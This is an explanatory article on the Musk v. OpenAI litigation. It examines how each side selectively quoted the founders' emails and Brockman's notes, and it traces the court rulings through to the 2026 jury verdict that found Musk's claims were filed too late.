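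Musk's partners were more hopeful about funding than OpenAI later implied. In September, Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions in donations. In the November notes, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and wrote that for the moment more dollars "wouldn't make us move faster". The billions were a long-term estimate, so they explain why the founders wanted a company eventually, but not why they needed one in 2017.

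OpenAI's claims about how much control Musk had wanted grew stronger over time. In March 2024 it wrote that he had wanted "majority equity, initial board control, and to be CEO", which is close to what he proposed. By December, "initial board control" had become "absolute control", a phrase Brockman and Sutskever had used in their letter to describe what they feared. The December post also quoted Musk's statement that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" without the end of the sentence, "but this will change quickly", although it printed the full email underneath.

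Karpathy, not Musk, wrote the best-known phrase in the March post, that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI said that Musk had forwarded an email containing the phrase, but did not name Karpathy as the author. The omission matters little, because Musk endorsed the email.

OpenAI also wrote that Musk left "saying that our probability of success was 0". The email with that figure dates from 26 December 2018, ten months after he left. OpenAI left out the email's condition, "without a dramatic change in execution and resources".

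Musk may well have said much the same in person when he left. The subject line of the December email was "I feel I should reiterate", so he had probably made the point before. On 1 February 2018 he wrote that even with Tesla the chance of counterbalancing Google was small, adding "It just isn't zero", so he presumably thought it was zero without Tesla. OpenAI therefore probably reported his opinion correctly, but it relies on its own recollection for the number he gave when he left.

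In its later timeline, OpenAI used the same December email to say that Musk "told us to raise" billions a year or forget it. He did write that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately", but as part of a prediction that it would fail. He then compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he called "hopelessly behind SpaceX".

The cut in the quotation about openness is more serious. OpenAI quoted Sutskever's 2016 email as far as "it's totally OK to not share the science...", followed by Musk's reply, "Yup". The ellipsis replaced Sutskever's remark in brackets that sharing everything was right for now. OpenAI also left out his opening argument about safety.

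With his "Yup," Musk did agree that OpenAI could become less open, so the missing words do not reverse the meaning. But he was agreeing to a later step, in reply to an argument about safety, not to keeping a model secret for money, which is what his lawsuit alleged OpenAI had done.

### Who released the September letter?

Within a week of the post, OpenAI asked the court to supervise discovery closely because it feared that Musk wanted to learn about its technology. Musk's own lawyers eventually released the letter that most undermined his account.

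On 5 August 2024 Musk sued again, in federal court, and this time alleged fraud. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had "intentionally courted and deceived" him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Accuses Sam Altman of Mishandling OpenAI in New Suit* (2024). In October OpenAI's lawyers mocked the change, writing that the Founding Agreement was "now lowercased and shunted to the back of the complaint", according to Fortune.

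On 14 November Musk, Zilis and xAI filed a *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) with 26 claims. In February Musk had written that Altman "appeared to share" his concerns about AI. Relying on many of the same emails, his lawyers now wrote that Altman had "feigned altruism" to get "free start-up capital". They described Altman's plan of June 2015, which Musk had earlier presented as the basis of an agreement, as an attempt at "wooing" him. The emails are good evidence of what Altman offered, but they cannot prove that he was insincere.

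Musk's lawyers were the first to publish the "Honest Thoughts" letter of 20 September 2017, in a set of emails attached to the complaint. OpenAI published it a month after that filing, on 13 December, and ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* credited OpenAI's post. The compiler of the email archive put a paperclip beside every item from OpenAI's posts, and the letter has none, so it came from the court papers. Capacity Media's *OpenAI, Tesla mulled buying Cerebras* also quoted the letter from a court filing.

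Musk had some reason to want the letter public, because in it Brockman and Sutskever questioned Altman's motives and admitted that the prospect of a financial return had driven their decisions. OpenAI's December post printed the whole letter, but its commentary above the letter quoted only what they had written about Musk.

The paperclips also show what else each side contributed, and that either side's documents alone leave out much of the negotiation. OpenAI released most of the evidence that Musk wanted a for-profit: his July email about changing course, his August "triggering event" email, and his plan for the board. Musk's exhibits included Zilis's list of the co-founders' worries about control and her report that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit.

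A smaller example is the launch of OpenAI LP in 2019. OpenAI wrote that it had sent Musk the announcement in advance, and that his only feedback was to ask it to state explicitly that he had no financial interest. Altman did send Musk a draft on 6 March, but Musk made his request on 11 March, after the launch, when he forwarded a Bloomberg article about it. Musk's 2024 complaint gives the correct timing but doesn't mention that Altman had sent him a draft.

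### Brockman's notes

Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's 2017 journal and call notes in a filing. In its answer on 16 January 2026, OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking and published longer passages with its own commentary.

| Subject | What Musk's lawyers quoted | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's aim, September 2017 | OpenAI should remain an "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" | Musk was planning a "transition from non-profit" to a "B-corp or C-corp or something" |
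| The co-founders' preference, 6 November | "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" | "it's not super clear how we get there" |
| Committing to the nonprofit | "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | Brockman's plan to tell Musk about their concerns instead |
| Honesty with Musk | "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit | The for-profit they still wanted was "just without him" |
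| Converting to a B-corp without Musk | "that'd be pretty morally bankrupt" | Brockman had just come from a meeting with Musk that he thought had gone as well as it could |

The quotation about philanthropy is the most misleading. Musk's lawyers used it to argue that he had insisted that OpenAI remain philanthropic, but he was asking how to turn it into a company. He told Brockman and Sutskever that he would work out "the whole B-corp thing" the next day.

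OpenAI's commentary on that call is also inaccurate. OpenAI said that Sutskever, not Musk, had suggested tying the company to OpenAI's mission, but in the notes Musk calls the new entity "essentially philanthropic" before Sutskever says anything about it. OpenAI also claimed that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", in which a nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation. Musk said only that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form", and nobody on the call said it would be in charge.

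OpenAI also added recollections of what Musk had said, and these changed between its posts. In December 2024 it wrote that Musk "didn't care about equity personally" and only needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. In January 2026 it repeated the $80 billion figure but wrote that he had said he needed and deserved a majority. He may have said both, on different calls.

Context matters most for "it was a lie". Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, and Brockman was working out why they could not honestly say yes. It would have been a lie only if they had committed and then created a company, and OpenAI maintains that they never made that commitment. The next words in the notes support this reading, since Brockman planned to tell Musk that they had concerns and wanted to see how much they could raise. Musk's lawyers presented the line as Brockman fretting about concealing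 his plans, but it reads better as his reason for not making a promise.

Brockman likewise used "morally bankrupt" to describe something he thought they should not do. Musk had just told them to go ahead and try to raise donations, and had offered to take a lesser title if it helped. Brockman concluded it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him".

It is harder to say whether OpenAI later did what Brockman had condemned. Musk left by his own choice and, by OpenAI's account, encouraged his former partners to raise billions. But OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, the form Brockman called a "b-corp", and Musk has no part in it.

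Other lines look no better in context. In the same entry, Brockman wrote, "The true answer is that we want him out." Musk's lawyers had not included that sentence in the extracts OpenAI was answering, so OpenAI itself made it public. Brockman also wrote that he could not see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". OpenAI said the founders had privately considered removing Musk from the board but decided against it, partly because Sutskever thought it would be immoral.

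Brockman expected that Musk's story "will correctly be" that they had not been honest with him, and "correctly" is the hardest word for OpenAI to explain. OpenAI replied that their preference for a B-corp was no secret, and that they had asked Zilis in October whether one was still possible. She told them that Musk might consider it, but not for six to nine months. That conversation was about a company with Musk in it, and OpenAI did not claim that anyone had told him they wanted one "just without him". Musk's lawyers cut those three words, the most damaging part of the sentence, perhaps because they were also a reminder that the earlier for-profit plan had included him.

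OpenAI's longer version also omits part of the notes. It breaks off directly after "just without him" and resumes with Musk replying that fundraising is "super hard". This leaves out what Brockman and Sutskever had just told him, which is the part that would best show whether Brockman acted on his worry about honesty.

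## What did the courts decide?

In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding, so no court decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him. In March 2025 she had called that question a "toss-up" and refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring, and in January 2026 she ruled that a jury should hear it.

### From one lawsuit to 26 claims

In June 2024, Musk dropped his first lawsuit, which he had filed in a California state court. In November, he expanded his federal lawsuit to 26 claims and added Microsoft, Reid Hoffman and Deannah Templeton, a longtime Microsoft employee, as defendants. Some of the new claims accused OpenAI and Microsoft of breaking antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, and had little to do with his donations.

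OpenAI countersued on 9 April 2025, accusing Musk of a "relentless" campaign of press attacks, harassing legal claims and "a sham bid" for its assets (OpenAI, 2025). Musk had led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for those assets in February. He asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims, but *Elon Musk to face OpenAI’s counterclaims in high-stakes 2026 Jury Trial* (Poddar, 2025) reported in August that she had refused.

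### Musk asks for a pause

By late 2024 OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control of its business. On 29 November Musk's lawyers asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops conduct while a case is pending. They wrote that "Plaintiffs and the public need a pause" (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024, *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*).

A preliminary injunction gives a plaintiff much of what he wants before anyone has tested his evidence, so the test is demanding. He must show that he will probably win the case, that he will probably suffer irreparable harm (harm a later judgment could not undo) without the order, that the balance of fairness favours him, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also accepts a weaker case that raises only "serious questions"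 about who should win, if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favour.

On 4 March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four requests by Musk and his co-plaintiffs in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Three failed for reasons unrelated to the founders' emails.

**Restrictions on investors.** Musk and xAI alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had organized a boycott by ordering investors not to fund competitors. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could not bring this claim himself, because any injury was xAI's. xAI relied on three news articles, which she gave little weight as hearsay, and could not produce a statement from any investor confirming its theory. It also had no evidence that Microsoft had agreed to a boycott. Altman denied the allegation in a declaration, writing that certain investors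 with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in a competitor. The judge also saw no irreparable harm, since xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors.

**Shared directors.** American law forbids one person from serving on the boards of two large competitors. Hoffman had sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft until March 2023, and Templeton had attended OpenAI's board as a non-voting observer until July 2024. A defendant usually cannot escape a lawsuit by stopping the conduct after being sued, but both had left before Musk raised the claim in November 2024, and he offered no evidence that the conduct would start again.

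**Self-dealing.** Musk and Zilis wanted to stop OpenAI from doing business with companies in which its leaders had a financial interest. California law limits who may sue over such deals to the attorney general, the charity itself, its current members, directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general authorizes. Musk and Zilis had both left OpenAI, and the attorney general had not answered their request for authorization.

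The remaining request, to stop the conversion to a for-profit, was the one that concerned the founding promise.

### Why the promise was a "toss-up"

A donor who gives money without restrictions has no control over how it is used. To stop the conversion, Musk had to show that his gifts had created either a contract or a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use donated property for a stated charitable purpose. California courts prefer to treat a restricted gift as a trust rather than a conditional gift, which a donor can take back only if the document making the gift expressly allows it.

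Musk had no such document. He relied on seven emails and exchanges from 2015 to 2017, including "Agree on all" and "This is the final straw", and on his own angry posts from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI argued that no evidence showed that anyone had solicited his money on these terms. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, finding the emails "highly suggestive" because they described the laboratory's altruistic aims and Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk when he seemed upset. But the emails did not show that he would probably win, and other evidence implied that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit.

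She read two of the emails more favourably to Musk than their full context supports. She read Zilis's August 2017 email as describing a corporate structure that Altman and Brockman had proposed, but it was a list of questions about Musk's control. She also read Musk's "final straw" email as annoyance at moves towards profit, but he was replying to the "Honest Thoughts" letter.

After calling the main question a toss-up, the judge considered what would follow if there was a trust. An injunction would benefit the public, because OpenAI's founding documents dedicated it to charitable purposes and not to anyone's private gain. Fairness would also favour Musk, since Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She agreed that there is "significant and irreparable harm" when the public's money, in the form of donors' tax deductions, funds a nonprofit's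 conversion into a for-profit. But she noted that Musk's own bid for OpenAI's assets undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

Her order set out the easier version of the test, under which serious questions about the merits can be enough. But she denied the request because Musk had not shown that he would probably win, without explaining why serious questions were not enough. She may have thought that the balance of hardships could not tip sharply towards him while the trust itself was in doubt.

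### A defeat for Musk and a warning to OpenAI

The judge denied all four orders Musk wanted, so OpenAI could continue restructuring. The judge also dismissed the claims about shared directors and self-dealing.

But the judge had also strongly indicated that, if Musk proved a trust existed, she would be inclined to block the plan to remove the business from the nonprofit's control, Fortune (2025) reported. For the purposes of the motion, she accepted Musk's standing, meaning his right to bring the case, following a modern trend that lets donors enforce the trusts they create. Some commentators mistakenly thought that only doubts about his standing had stopped her from blocking the plan. The obstacle was that he had not proved a trust existed, and legal experts were divided on whether one did. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor, told Fortune that without a binding contract a donor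 cannot stop a nonprofit from converting, and compared Musk to a parent trying to choose a grown child's career.

The warning was therefore real but conditional, and it explains why Gonzalez Rogers offered an early trial. She thought that an unlawful conversion could harm the public and that the full case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028. She proposed trying the conversion claim in autumn 2025, possibly with the related contract claims, and putting the rest on hold. Toberoff told Varona that Musk would accept. On 4 April, Gonzalez Rogers set a jury trial for spring 2026, according to Reuters' *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year* (2025).

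That month twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case, in support of Musk. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed it for them. They argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. One called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about his part in making departing employees sign lifetime promises not to criticize the company. The accusation bears on Altman's honesty as a witness, but not on what he promised Musk in 2015. The same month, California's attorney general, who normally enforces charitable trusts, declined to join the lawsuit, so Musk had to press the case as a private donor.

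On 5 May OpenAI dropped the plan to separate its business from the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received 26 percent of the shares, while Microsoft received 27 percent. The lawsuit may have contributed to the change of plan, but OpenAI also needed to satisfy the state of California, which approved the new structure, as Briefly's *It Looks Like Elon Musk's Suit Against OpenAI Over Abandoned Nonprofit Mission* noted. A practical weakness of the foundation's control is that, by the time of the trial, its board and the company's were identical except for one person, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*.

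### Why the case went to trial

OpenAI next asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a court can grant only when no material fact is in real dispute. It argued, among other things, that Musk had no standing to enforce any terms because he had given much of his money through Y Combinator's charitable arm and donor-advised funds.

Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument on 15 January 2026. Her ruling, on FindLaw, says that Musk used Y Combinator's arm on OpenAI's instructions, and that the arm had assured him beforehand that it could pass the money on. Everyone involved knew where the money was going, so it would have been odd for Musk to lose his right to sue because of the route it took.

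She also found enough evidence of a trust for a jury to consider. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she called the evidence unclear but pointed to the two conditions Musk said he had attached to his gifts. On the fraud claim, she cited messages from late 2017 in which Brockman discussed abandoning the nonprofit structure, Briefly reported. In September 2017, Zilis had told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with that structure. A jury could conclude from this evidence that the two men had misled Musk or that they had changed their minds.

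Musk faced an easier legal test in January 2026 than in March 2025, and his case had not become much stronger. The first time, he had to show that he would probably win. The second time, he had to show only that a reasonable jury could side with him. An evenly balanced case would fail the first test and pass the second. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reports that his claims of fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust all survived, though the judge narrowed those against Microsoft.

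### Three weeks in Oakland

Musk dropped the fraud claims in April, just before the trial. Fortune (2026) reported that this left two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense). Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. He no longer had to prove that his partners had lied to him at the start, although much of the testimony still concerned their honesty.

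That month he also changed his demands, asking for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity instead of to himself, and for the court to remove Altman from its board. OpenAI called the late change a "legal ambush". Piedmont Exedra reported that he sought $134 billion, while *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the sum at $150 billion. Musk also wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

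Jury selection began on 27 April 2026. The jurors, six women and three men, heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days. The jury was advisory, so the judge could adopt or reject its verdict. She planned to hear evidence on damages and other remedies in a second phase.

Gonzalez Rogers kept AI's threat to human survival out of the trial. Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher, testified for Musk, but she did not let him use the word "extinction" because she thought it would prejudice the jury. Musk therefore could not present his most dramatic reason for wanting a nonprofit to build AGI. That reason had little bearing on the legal question, though, since a charity can breach a trust whether or not its work is dangerous.

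### How the jury found that Musk was too late

A statute of limitations sets the deadline for filing a claim. FindLaw, in its account of the verdict, gave the limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Counting back from the federal lawsuit of 5 August 2024 gives these dates:

| Claim | Time limit | Too late if the clock started before |
|---|---|---|
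| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |

The parties disagreed about when the limitations period began. Musk argued that it should start when he discovered the wrong rather than when it occurred. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reported his testimony that he understood how far OpenAI had departed from its mission only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. According to FindLaw, starting the period then would have put both claims within the deadline.

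OpenAI answered that Musk had known, or could have known, much earlier. It had announced its for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, in March 2019, and Microsoft had publicly invested $1 billion in it later that year. Altman had also emailed Musk a draft of the OpenAI LP announcement, and within days Musk had asked OpenAI to make clear that he had no stake. Musk then kept paying OpenAI's rent for about 18 months.

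Those emails leave no serious doubt that Musk knew about the for-profit arm more than two years before the earlier cut-off date. Reuters reported that he told the jury he had not read the "fine print" about OpenAI becoming a for-profit. That is a weak answer from a co-founder whom Altman had written to directly. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment.

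Musk's better argument was that he was not suing over the creation of a for-profit arm. A nonprofit can own a business that funds its work, and he had described OpenAI LP in roughly that way in his 2024 state complaint. On this view, the breach occurred later, when the business came to dominate the charity. But it is hard to say exactly when that happened, and Musk needed a date after August 2021. A late date was even harder to argue because, in his federal complaint, he accused Altman and Brockman of planning to exploit him from the beginning.

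The jurors deliberated from 8:30 to 10:23 on the morning of 18 May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. They unanimously found that Musk had filed both claims too late. On the verdict form, they answered only the questions about timing, The Decoder (2026) reported. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether anyone had misled him. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the trust claim.

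### The judge's decision and what remains

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Ruwitch. She added that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it. The second phase, which had already begun, stopped.

Musk called the judge a "terrible activist Oakland judge, who simply used the jury as a fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The decision was legally hers, but nine jurors had unanimously reached the same conclusion. Her earlier rulings had also helped Musk twice, by offering him an early trial and by refusing to end the case before trial. He also wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, although the jury had not found that they had stolen anything.

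Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, called the decision "technical" and said he would ask Judge Gonzalez Rogers to allow an appeal before she resolved the rest of the case. She suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and the question of when Musk learned what OpenAI was doing is largely factual.

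Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were among the claims that the judge had put on hold for the early trial and that were still open in July 2026. She appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate these and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). On 10 July, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could lead to a hearing of his antitrust claims. They doubted that those claims would succeed, given the judge's earlier scepticism. Witnesses at the trial had also spent three weeks describing how fiercely AI companies compete, as Swift (2026) noted in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*,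 and that testimony may not have helped Musk's antitrust case.
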